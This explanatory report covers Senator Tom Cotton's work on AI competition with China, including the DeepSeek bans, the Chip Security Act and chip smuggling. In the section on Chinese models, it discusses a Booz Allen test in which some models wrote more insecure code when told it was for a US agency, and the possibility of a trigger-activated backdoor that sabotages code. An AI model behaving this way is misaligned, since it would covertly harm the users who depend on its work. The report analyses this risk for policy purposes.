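# Tom Cotton as Senate Intelligence Committee chairman and AI competition with China

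## How does Cotton see the AI contest with China, and how did he respond to DeepSeek?

Tom Cotton, a Republican from Arkansas and former Army officer, has served in the Senate since 2015. He became chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee in January 2025, when Republicans took control of the chamber. Cotton treats artificial intelligence as a contest the United States has to win against "Communist China", his usual name for the country. He has pressed that view in letters to senior officials, in his own bills and in his committee's legislation.

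The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence oversees the CIA, the National Security Agency and the other US spy agencies. Its members receive secret briefings that most senators do not, hold open and closed hearings, question the president's nominees for the top intelligence jobs and can issue subpoenas. Each year the committee and its House counterpart write the Intelligence Authorization Act, which sets rules and budgets for the agencies. The 2026 version became law as part of the yearly defense policy bill (NDAA), the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), with the sums in a classified schedule. The vice chairman, Virginia Democrat Mark Warner in 2025 and 2026, leads the minority.

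The Intelligence Committee has no authority over trade. Senate rules give export controls to the Banking Committee, on which Cotton does not sit. If he wants tighter limits on technology sales to China, he has to persuade the Commerce Department or win support for a bill from colleagues on other committees. He has tried the second route with his Chip Security Act, which aims to keep exported chips from reaching unauthorized users.

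Export controls are rules that forbid selling certain goods abroad or require a government license to do so. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces them. It also keeps the Entity List of foreign organizations that US firms may not supply with controlled goods without a license. BIS added the Chinese AI developer Z.ai to the list in January 2025, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the congressional US-China Economic and Security Review Commission. The most important goods for AI are graphics processing units, or AI chips, which were first built for video games but are also very good at the arithmetic inside AI models. Developers run thousands of them together to train a model and need more to serve it to customers. Washington has restricted sales of the most powerful chips to China since October 2022 and keeps revising the rules.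 The latest revision, a November 2026 interim rule to close a loophole, followed a scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia, according to *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026).

### DeepSeek's R1 and the letter to Vought

On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek, a company founded two years earlier by a Chinese hedge fund manager, released a model called R1. It works through a problem in written steps before answering, and it came close to the best American systems on mathematics and coding tests. DeepSeek said the final training run for R1's base model cost less than $6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments. R1 was also open-weight, meaning anyone could download its trained parameters and run it. Within days DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app on the iPhone, ahead of ChatGPT, and on January 27 Nvidia lost close to $600 billion in market value.

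Officials in Washington had expected export controls to keep Chinese developers well behind. Luong took R1 as a sign that Chinese labs could approach the frontier despite the controls. R1 was weaker evidence that controls do not work, because DeepSeek had trained the underlying model on chips that Nvidia designed to fit the first version of the rules and sold legally to China until the United States tightened the rules in late 2023. Members of both parties compared the DeepSeek app to TikTok, fearing that it would give China data on Americans and a new channel for disinformation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tom Cotton asks Trump to ban China's DeepSeek from government devices*. Researchers had also found that the chatbot censored criticism of the Chinese Communist Party.

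Cotton took up the data problem in a February 21, 2025 letter to Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which issues instructions to federal agencies. The Office of Senator Tom Cotton's *Chairman Cotton to Director Vought* (2025) reproduces the letter in full. Cotton urged an immediate ban on the use of DeepSeek and all other Chinese-developed AI tools by federal departments and agencies. In his two numbered requests, however, he asked only for any guidance OMB had circulated on AI from adversary countries and any restrictions already in force.

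In his main argument, Cotton wrote that Chinese security and data laws compel companies to give the party's intelligence agencies "any and all data", so whatever a federal employee typed into DeepSeek could reach Beijing and give it early notice of American policy. The laws are narrower than that, requiring organizations to support intelligence work and to hand over data when security authorities need it for an investigation. But a Chinese company has little practical way to refuse, and DeepSeek's privacy policy said it stored users' data in China, so his argument holds up well enough for government devices.

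Cotton's other two points were weaker. He cited a DeepSeek database containing users' chat histories that Wiz, a cloud security firm, had found open to the internet. DeepSeek secured it after Wiz reported it, and the exposure was evidence of negligent engineering, not of spying. Cotton also cited India and South Korea as allies that had banned DeepSeek for government purposes. Several South Korean ministries had blocked it, but India's measure was a finance ministry notice telling staff to keep AI tools, including ChatGPT, off office devices.

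### What Congress banned

House members introduced a bill that February, modeled on the 2022 TikTok ban, to take DeepSeek off federal devices. Congress enacted narrower measures in two separate provisions of the December 2025 defense bill.

AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* gave the secretary of defense 30 days to require the removal of "covered artificial intelligence" from the Defense Department's systems and devices. The term covers any AI developed by DeepSeek, and any from High Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, or from a firm that High Flyer owns, funds, supports or holds at least 20% of. Contractors may not use such AI "with respect to the performance of a contract with the Department", but they may still use DeepSeek in their commercial work. The secretary can grant waivers case by case for research, testing, counterterrorism and similar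 operations, and mission-critical functions.

The rule for other Chinese developers is much weaker. The secretary only had to "consider" guidance excluding AI from companies based in China or another adversary country, or on certain government lists. Contractors must follow such guidance if he issues it. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) summarizes section 1532 as a general ban on systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, which overstates the mandatory part. The law firm Freshfields advises that even subcontractors and suppliers should expect to certify compliance with the DeepSeek rule, with liability for fraud against the government if they get it wrong.

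The second provision, section 6604, is part of the Intelligence Authorization Act, which Cotton's committee writes. According to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*, the provision required the director of national intelligence to develop standards within 60 days for removing "the DeepSeek application" and its successors from the spy agencies' national security systems, including those run by contractors. Like the first provision, it makes exceptions for research and national security.

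Neither provision binds civilian agencies, their contractors or private companies. The government-wide ban that Cotton had requested from Vought was still not law, though some agencies had blocked DeepSeek on their own.

### From leaked data to dependence

By the summer of 2026, DeepSeek was one of several Chinese developers with strong open-weight models. In July, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which approached the best American systems at least six months before many observers had expected, according to Fortune (2026). US startups and Fortune 500 companies were quietly adopting Chinese models to hold down their AI bills, a shift that began before K3, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), citing Axios, reports that Trump administration officials were weighing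 purchasing restrictions and security warnings instead of an outright ban.

On July 29 Cotton wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whom he later accused of ignoring his warnings about smuggled chips. The letter is the fullest statement of his strategy. In it Cotton (2026) grants that the United States leads in the most advanced closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's own service. He worries that this lead may not be enough, because customers who want lower prices and more flexibility are turning to Chinese models as a "good enough" alternative, and whoever supplies the world's everyday AI gets to set its standards. He wants foreign customers to build on US models instead, "where we can set standards, norms, and dependencies".

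He asks for three things:

- strict export controls on advanced computing and chipmaking equipment, to deny China the frontier and limit its ability to serve customers worldwide;
- an extension of the DeepSeek bans to more Chinese models, with a government-wide ban on their use by contractors;
- active support for an American open-weight ecosystem.

Lutnick could act on the first request largely alone, since BIS is part of his department. Other agencies, including OMB, control most government-wide contracting rules. Cotton doesn't name a program or a sum of money in his third request.

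Cotton's 2026 letter does not mention China's data laws, the core of his 2025 letter. His example in 2025 was a federal employee typing secrets into a Chinese app. In 2026 his examples are American companies that used Chinese models in their products or were considering it: Airbnb, whose customer-service chatbot uses Alibaba's Qwen; the coding tool Cursor, which uses Kimi; and Microsoft, which was considering DeepSeek for one of its office assistants.

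Others in Congress support the same argument with a precedent. A November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), from a joint investigation with the House China committee, notes that small US phone carriers kept buying Huawei and ZTE equipment after a 2012 warning because it was cheap and it worked, and that removing it later cost billions. The comparison is only partly apt, because a company can often replace an AI model by changing suppliers, without removing physical equipment. But the code the model has already written remains, as does any product tuned closely to its behavior.

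### Two claims in the letter

Cotton writes that, by one report's estimate, "nearly 80% of U.S. startups" build applications on Chinese models. His footnote cites Luong's paper, which attributes the number to a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and calls it "a rough estimate". Chatham House's *Low-cost Chinese AI models forge ahead, even in the US* (2025) quotes the partner, Martin Casado, as saying of the AI entrepreneurs he sees, "I'd say 80 per cent chance" that they were using a Chinese open-source model. The figure for all American startups therefore rests on an investor's offhand guess about the founders who come to him. It is also unclear whether he meant every founder or only those who build on open models.

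Adoption is substantial. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, in August 2025, though that count is global. The House Homeland Security Committee found Chinese open-weight models "already widely used across the American economy" but added that much of the use is hard to track. Nobody has a reliable figure for American use, and the 80% figure should not be treated as one.

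The letter also claims that Chinese models "generate lower quality, more vulnerable code when the user is American". This rests on *What's in America's Code?* (2026), for which Booz Allen, a large federal contractor, tested four Chinese models and one American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers gave each model the same coding job, such as building an administrator's console, with and without a phrase saying the code was for a US government agency. They then scored the security flaws.

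The flaw score of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder rose by 130% with the government phrase. The scores of two other Chinese models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and MiniMax M2.5, also got worse, one by 20% and the other by 5%. Kimi K2.5's score did not change, and Claude's improved by 18%.

These results are a reason for caution, but they do not support the sentence in the letter. The published comparison concerns code for a federal agency, not American users in general, although Booz Allen sometimes words its finding more broadly. The company says it has no proof anyone introduced the flaws on purpose, and calls the work a snapshot from a single experiment. According to Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code? (Technical Appendix)*, only 1,016 of 3,389 test runs yielded code that the team scored for flaws, and all the prompts behind the findings were in English. The test included only one American model, which makes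 it hard to separate the effect of a model's country from ordinary differences between products. Booz Allen, which sells security work to the government, recommends banning the models.

Kimi's result matters most for Cotton's argument. He raises the coding study because large defense contractors use Cursor, whose agent runs on a Kimi model. The investor Tunguz (2026) confirms that Cursor built its Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5. But K2.5 is the one Chinese model in the study whose code got no worse for the government, and it had the best security results of the four. Still, Cotton's example exposes a gap in the law. The mandatory part of section 1532 does not cover Moonshot, so a contractor may use Kimi even on defense work unless the defense secretary issues guidance against it.

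### An app in China and a model on your own machine

Cotton's 2025 argument applies in full to DeepSeek's app, which sends every user's questions to DeepSeek's servers. The company can keep the text, Chinese authorities can demand it, and a careless engineer can expose it.

A company that downloads an open-weight model can run it on its own computers or on rented space from an American cloud provider. The developer in China then receives no conversations that it could have to hand over under China's data laws, unless the company's own software sends them out. The remaining concern is how training has shaped the model's behavior. The model may avoid subjects that Beijing censors. All four Chinese models in the Booz Allen test refused some US government tasks on topics sensitive in China but accepted matching tasks about Russia. The model may also be easier to attack, as the US National Institute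 of Standards and Technology found for DeepSeek's models in an evaluation that Luong cites.

In principle, the model may also contain a backdoor. A developer could train it to act normally until it meets a particular phrase or setting, and then to write flawed code. Its parameters are billions of numbers that nobody can read like a program, so a tester who doesn't know the trigger could find it only by chance. Cotton is referring to this problem when he writes that "auditing produces limited assurances". He cites no case of a backdoor in a released Chinese model, and Booz Allen saw none inserted in the code that its models wrote. The possibility alone may be enough to rule out using the model in a weapons program, but it is a much weaker reason for a retailer to give up a cheap chatbot.

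Section 6604 of the 2025 law removes the DeepSeek application or service, while section 1532 covers any AI that DeepSeek developed, including a copy of R1 running on a Pentagon server with no connection to China.

### The case for using Chinese models, and Cotton's answer

The first advantage of Chinese models is price. In January 2026, China's Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens (the word fragments AI companies bill by), while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81. Luong reports that the two had equal scores on a leading index of model quality. The Wire China (2025) cites a Chinese ranking group's estimate that Chinese models typically cost about a fifth as much as foreign ones. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, called Qwen, another Chinese model, "very good" and "also fast and cheap".

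Companies also value control over the software. They can retrain an open-weight model on their own data, keep that data in-house and go on using the model whatever its developer does later. Even the House chairmen investigating Chinese models acknowledged, in a letter to DoorDash that the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) released in July, that the models offer lower costs, more customization and an alternative to "a small number of proprietary" suppliers. Five days before Cotton wrote to Lutnick, a group including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Palantir signed a letter urging Washington to preserve access to downloadable models. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) adds that Anthropic did not sign, but that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed a blanket ban and preferred controls based on a model's capability and potential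 for misuse. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told CNBC, in remarks that Slashdot carried, that banning China's open models altogether is "ultimately impossible", though the government can bar them from its own purchasing.

Cotton's proposal fits within that limit, since he does not ask Lutnick to ban private companies from using Chinese AI. He accepts that for many commercial jobs "price may be more important than raw capability", and wants American firms to offer cheap, efficient models alongside the most powerful ones. The contractor ban is partly meant to encourage this by sending "an unmistakable demand signal for American alternatives". He predicts that customers everywhere will prefer the American product if given the choice.

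That prediction is the weakest part of the plan. American open-weight models already exist. OpenAI released two in August 2025, after its chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the company was "on the wrong side of history" about openness (Fortune, 2025). A year later Nolan (2026), in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, still found companies looking to Chinese models. The House investigators concluded in November 2026 that the United States lacks an open-weight model with the price and performance the market demands. Until someone builds one, a ban would leave contractors paying more or using less capable models. That may be acceptable for military software, but it is harder to defend for every firm that sells to the government.

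Export controls, the first part of the plan, also do less to limit this kind of spread than to limit the training of new frontier models. A chip shortage limits how many customers Moonshot can serve from its own data centers, but a customer in Ohio can still download the model and run it on American hardware. Luong similarly points out that small, specialized models need little advanced computing to train or use. Cotton's best reply is that China may have made some of its progress by evading the controls. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, the White House science adviser said on July 22 that Moonshot may have trained models on advanced systems it was not authorized to obtain. If so, stricter enforcement could still slow the next Kimi, though it would not recall the models already in circulation.

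On November 12, 2026, Cotton extended his campaign against Chinese suppliers to hardware. He asked Lutnick to bar the memory-chip maker CXMT from the US market and deny it American technology, according to Reuters' *Republican senator urges ban on Chinese chipmaker CXMT from US market* (2026).

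## What would the Chip Security Act require, and would it work?

Export controls work mainly before a chip leaves the country. Afterwards, BIS has no reliable way to know where the chip is, according to a researcher quoted in Mulligan's *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). Smugglers exploit this by buying through shell companies in countries that can import the chips, then sending them on to China. Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on May 8, 2025 to make this smuggling easier to detect. A week later, eight House members from both parties introduced a companion bill, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The House bill's lead sponsor was Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican.

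### Cotton's bill, duty by duty

The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) covers chips and computers that BIS already controls for their AI performance, mainly under classification numbers 3A090 and 4A090. These include data-center chips such as Nvidia's H100, the servers built around them, and a few of the most powerful gaming cards. The bill does not cover ordinary laptops and phones.

Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the commerce secretary would have to require location verification on every covered chip before anyone exports it, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. The rule would apply to shipments to any country, Britain as well as Malaysia. The bill doesn't specify a method, requiring only that the techniques be "feasible and appropriate" on the day of enactment. Chips already abroad would be exempt unless their owners resold them or moved them to another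 country.

The second duty would require any exporter with a license or other authorization to report promptly to the head of BIS if it obtained credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, that the wrong user had it, or that someone had tried to tamper with it. Tampering includes attempts to disable or spoof the location check. The bill does not require exporters to look for such information, so this duty would achieve little without the first one.

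The Commerce and Defense Departments would then have a year to study further mechanisms. These include "workload verification", which means confirming what kind of computing a chip is doing, and ways to change how an illegally acquired chip functions, which could mean slowing it down or switching it off. The departments would have to estimate what each mechanism costs, whether it creates new security holes and how much a smuggler would have to spend to defeat it at scale. If the secretary found any of them appropriate, he would have to require them within two more years. *Cotton Introduces Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Chips to America’s Adversaries* (2025), from Senator Tom Cotton's office, attributes the longer schedule to the years it takes to develop a new generation of chips.

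The secretary could also keep a register of each exported chip's location and current user. For three years, he would have to recommend ways to loosen export rules for chips with good security. Cotton presented this as a benefit to the industry, since a government that can check on exported chips has less reason to refuse a sale.

### What the House changed

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version on March 26, 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to China. Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act* reports a 42–0 vote, while Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote.

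The softening had begun long before. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), dated July 15, changes "180 days" to "one year" and "outfitted with" to "secured by". The second change matters because "secured by" can plausibly cover a warehouse inspection, while "outfitted with" cannot. The committee's text, quoted by Rehman (2026) in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, lists periodic on-site audits among the mechanisms that Commerce may accept.

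Huizenga softened it again in June 2026, when he offered the bill as an amendment to the defense bill.

| | Cotton's bill, May 2025 | House committee, March 2026 | Huizenga's amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mechanism due | 180 days | One year | One year |
| What it must do | Verify the chip's location | Show whether the chip has gone illegally to a country of concern, as far as practicable | The same, as far as Commerce's own recommendations provide |
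| Reports of diversion or tampering | Mandatory in 180 days | Mandatory in one year | Optional |
| Study of further mechanisms | One year | Two years | Two years |
| Adopting those found appropriate | Mandatory | Optional | Optional |

The changes brought some improvements. A military contractor or research laboratory that keeps its computers off the internet can comply through an audit. The June text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), lets Commerce set different requirements for different regions and buyers according to the risk of diversion. It also makes Commerce report on costs and methods within 210 days, before the requirement takes effect, whereas Cotton's bill would impose its first mandate before the study.

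But Congress would lose the guarantee that anyone electronically checks where a chip is. Under the June text, Commerce could accept an American company's statement that all its chips are accounted for, provided the company kept continuous control of them. The secretary could also waive the whole requirement if he found that it unduly burdened American competitiveness, conflicted with national security and left a problem with foreign chips that his other powers had failed to solve. He would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification. Rehman calculates that stronger mechanisms might not become mandatory until about four years after passage. Cotton's bill set a limit of three years and required the secretary to adopt the mechanisms he had found appropriate.

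The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had asked for something in between, recommending exploring location verification for advanced chips to make sure they were not in countries of concern. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House China committee, says in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that the bill advances the plan "by implementing location verification". Cotton's text would have done that, but whether the committee's version does depends on which mechanism Commerce picks.

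### How to locate a chip by timing a signal

GPS is a poor tool for this job. Its signals are easy to fake and often cannot get through the walls of a data center. The method that Mulligan describes relies instead on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. It works roughly like this:

1. A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
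2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that its manufacturer built into the silicon, and sends it back.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature, which confirms that this particular chip answered.
4. Half the round-trip time, multiplied by the signal's speed, gives the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Light in optical fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond. Suppose an export license places a chip in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore, and a landmark in Singapore receives the chip's reply after 3 milliseconds. The signal can have traveled at most 600 km there and back, so the chip is within 300 km of Singapore. That is consistent with a data center in Johor and rules out Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, because the round trip would take at least 26 milliseconds even over a perfectly straight cable.

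A smuggler could leave a decoy computer in Johor to intercept the question, but the decoy couldn't answer without the chip's key. Forwarding the question to the chip in Shenzhen would delay the answer by at least 26 milliseconds.

A slow reply reveals much less about where the chip is. If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 3,000 km of the landmark, an area that includes both Johor and Shenzhen. Indirect cable routes, congested networks and busy computers can all slow a reply. Sending the query many times and keeping the fastest reply removes some of this delay, and other landmarks can narrow the area. The owner can still add a delay on purpose but can't subtract one. A missing reply is just as ambiguous, since the chip may be broken, in storage or on a network without internet access. In these cases BIS has a reason to send an inspector but does not yet have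 evidence of smuggling.

This still saves a lot of work. An honest data center operator can clear thousands of chips in seconds without letting anyone into the building, and BIS can send its few inspectors to the owners who cannot or will not do so. Mulligan cites research finding that fewer than 500 landmarks would give good accuracy worldwide. Accuracy matters most near China's borders. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so a chip would have to reply to a landmark there in well under 2 milliseconds to show that it is not in China.

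The more serious attack is to steal the key, which would let the decoy in Johor answer on time for a chip running in Shenzhen. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks, told Mulligan that Nvidia's key is on the chip itself, very small and difficult to remove. Someone with highly specialized tools might be able to remove it, but a smuggler would have to do so for every chip he wanted to hide.

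### Is it feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Trade associations also wanted the technology validated at global scale first. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that supports the bill, calls this a Catch-22 because the associations oppose the deployment needed for that validation. It adds that working prototypes already run on Nvidia's H100.

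Nvidia has been more positive than its association. Mulligan reports that the company acknowledged that a system sending limited data on a chip's location was technically feasible. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who cosponsors the House bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives went further in private technical discussions, reacting with "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Foster's account is secondhand, and he wants the bill to pass. But independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed with him that the technology was readily available, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling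 crackdown* relays a report that Google's parent company tracks its own AI chips in a similar way.

Nvidia has since put a version into use. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers. On November 30, 2026 it made the tool compulsory for "neoclouds" outside the United States, the newer companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. The software covers more than 100,000 data-center chips and uses server data and signal delays to assess whether the chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reports that Nvidia will also appoint a compliance chief who answers to chief executive Jensen Huang and the board.

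It is hard to keep calling location checks infeasible after that. The association's word "untested" is still partly fair, because a tool that works for cooperative customers has not yet been tested against smugglers determined to beat it. Fleet Intelligence also leaves gaps that a law could fill. Nvidia chose whom to cover and can change its mind, and a shell company that buys servers from a reseller may never install the software.

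### Backdoors, audits and cost

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market, contained a backdoor. The regulator pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that backdoors and kill switches would give hackers a way in and damage trust in American technology.

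The objection is weak for timed signals alone, because they reveal only how far the chip could be from the landmark, not the customer's data or what the chip is computing. But Cotton's bill also ordered a study of ways to alter smuggled chips. That gave foreign buyers reason to worry, since a mechanism that lets Washington disable a chip in Shenzhen could also disable one in Riyadh. Huizenga's amendment addresses this worry by stating that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch, a "geofencing" mechanism that limits a chip outside an approved area, or anything else that would meaningfully weaken cybersecurity. Without such controls, the bill would help investigators find the middleman, but a chip that had reached China would keep working for its new owner.

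Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, points out that audits described as "periodic" need not be random or sudden, so the owner may have time to stage the building. In one smuggling case, prosecutors allege that the defendants did something similar, setting up dummy servers at a warehouse and using hair dryers to move labels from one machine to another, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*. The Center for AI Safety reasonably defends audits as a safeguard for offline sites, but Commerce could still make the visits unannounced. It could also have inspectors check on the spot that each chip can produce a signed reply, since a secret key is much harder to copy than a sticker.

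Petrie, who used to write firmware at Intel, thinks Nvidia would need only a modest update to the built-in software of existing chips. Whoever runs the landmarks could rent space from cloud companies. The larger expense is staff to investigate slow replies, and Mulligan describes BIS as badly underfunded. Cotton's bill gives the bureau new powers and deadlines but no money.

The industry also fears losing customers to Huawei, which sells its own AI chips without American conditions. Cotton argues that verification would let Washington approve more sales to countries where smuggling is a risk. He may be right, but his bill requires only recommendations for looser rules, and a future secretary could ignore them.

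### Sales and rentals the bill would not stop

A location check can confirm only that a chip is where its license says it should be, so a chip licensed for Beijing would pass if it were there. This matters because the Trump administration has allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a chip one generation behind its Blackwell line, with case-by-case approval. Nvidia has since stopped those sales, but the policy remains. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

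Remote access also gets around the bill. A Chinese developer can rent chips in Johor over the internet and train a model on them while the chips' location reports remain accurate. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department has written separate rules on remote access, which affect data centers in Malaysia and Singapore in particular. Enforcing those rules requires knowing who the customer is, which distance measurements cannot establish.

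### The defense bill

Huizenga had drafted a chip security amendment to the previous year's defense bill, but it did not succeed. In July 2026, the Chip Security Act was one of three export control bills set to be added to the Senate's version of the new defense bill. The Chinese embassy objected to "inserting negative content about China" and warned of damage to global supply chains, according to Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

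The other two bills cover some of what Cotton's bill leaves out. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. It would also address Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips overseas. The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines from companies such as ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan, and give allied governments 150 days to align their own controls.

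Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last obstacle among congressional leaders. Cotton's original bill had gone to his committee in May 2025. On December 3, 2026, Scott signaled his support for the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quotes Politico. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott agreed to attach all three bills shortly before opening a hearing with Huang, and that House and Senate leaders had already accepted them. Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, who also backs all three, said that any chip leaving the country "should be tagged so we can tell what country it goes to".

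Negotiators had not released the final text by December 4, although they expected to do so within days. Faisal describes the chip security part as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which suggests that it keeps the House's choice of mechanisms. The other terms to look for are the deadline, the waiver and whether exporters must report diversion. If the president signs the bill in December with a one-year deadline, the first requirement would not have to take effect until December 2027. Cotton's original 180-day deadline would have required it by the end of June 2027.

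Foster already plans a stricter bill for the new year. It would require a license to operate an advanced chip, and a system would verify that license before the chip could connect.

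## What has Cotton done about chip smuggling, and why did he turn on the Commerce secretary?

Nobody has a reliable count of the controlled AI chips smuggled into China. Smugglers give customs a false destination, so researchers extrapolate from court cases, leaked contracts and sellers' offers. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, according to a congressional letter from the office of Representative Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat. Even 10,000 would be a serious number, since DeepSeek trained R1's base model on about 2,000 chips.

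Cotton has cited a Financial Times estimate that about $1 billion of controlled chips reached China in three months of 2025. The newspaper based the estimate on sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people who knew the trade. If a chip and its share of the server cost $50,000, a rough guess at black-market prices, that would be 20,000 chips. A year at that pace would fall within the think tank's range. But those months followed a tightening of the rules, which gave Chinese buyers an unusual reason to turn to smugglers. Reporters can also count only the deals they find.

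Prosecutions give a rough minimum for the scale of smuggling. In December 2025 the Justice Department said it had shut down a ring that exported at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. In March 2026 it charged Super Micro employees in a scheme that Cotton puts at billions of dollars. If prosecutors prove it, that case alone would exceed everything the Financial Times traced. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, has said he fears the smuggling his bureau catches is "just the tip of the iceberg". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, did not acknowledge until December 3, 2026 that smugglers were getting his company's advanced chips into China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

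### The route through Singapore and Malaysia

Until November 2026, a company could in practice ship AI chips to Singapore or Malaysia without a US license, as long as the customer was not headquartered in China or another restricted country. The Biden administration had written a rule that would have required licenses across much of the world. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

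A smuggler's shell company in Singapore or Malaysia could therefore order servers legally, supposedly for a data center in the region. It could then send them to China with new labels or false papers, either directly or through another country such as Thailand. In early 2025, Singapore officials raided more than 20 locations and charged three people with falsifying paperwork for Nvidia chips officially bound for Malaysia.

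The old rules also did not clearly forbid renting out chips in Malaysia to Chinese developers over the internet. A data-center company could therefore be smuggling chips, exploiting this loophole, or both. That makes it hard to judge Megaspeed, the Singapore company at the center of Cotton's campaign, from its purchases alone.

### Three letters to Lutnick

Cotton wrote to Lutnick about Megaspeed on October 13, 2025, four days after the New York Times published an investigation of the company. In the letter, he describes Megaspeed as a spin-off of 7Road, a Chinese government-owned cloud company (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2025). He writes that billions of dollars of chips began flowing to Megaspeed after an American company met with a former Chinese state media reporter who had held executive roles there. Megaspeed's purchases equaled nearly 2% of the American company's worldwide data-center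 sales the previous year.

The other details in the letter fit the usual smuggling route. Megaspeed's offices in Malaysia and Singapore were nearly empty, and its few employees there rarely saw the executives, who mostly lived in China. US officials had found controlled chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data center. Megaspeed stopped ordering from Nvidia once the two countries began cracking down on smuggling. Cotton asked Commerce to investigate the company, including any "ties to U.S chip companies".

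The five footnotes in Cotton's letter cite only public sources: four news reports and a Truth Social post by President Trump. The letter does not show what, if anything, his committee's classified sources added. Cotton did not criticize Lutnick in it. He wrote that smuggling "undermines the President" and presented the investigation as help for Trump's policy.

On October 30 he wrote another letter, which credits Malaysian officials with trying to stop diversion and asks Commerce to help them (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2025). He suggests that American officials could show Malaysia how to screen foreign investors and find the real owners of new data-center companies. They could also work with willing chipmakers to put anti-diversion software and firmware on chips going to Malaysia, and in return those shipments could clear customs faster.

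This was a sensible way to test the technology behind his Chip Security Act. Commerce could have started without a new law, companies would have had a reason to take part, and a failure in one country would have done little harm. It would not have caught determined smugglers, because they would not have volunteered. But Congress could have used the results in its debate over whether location checks work.

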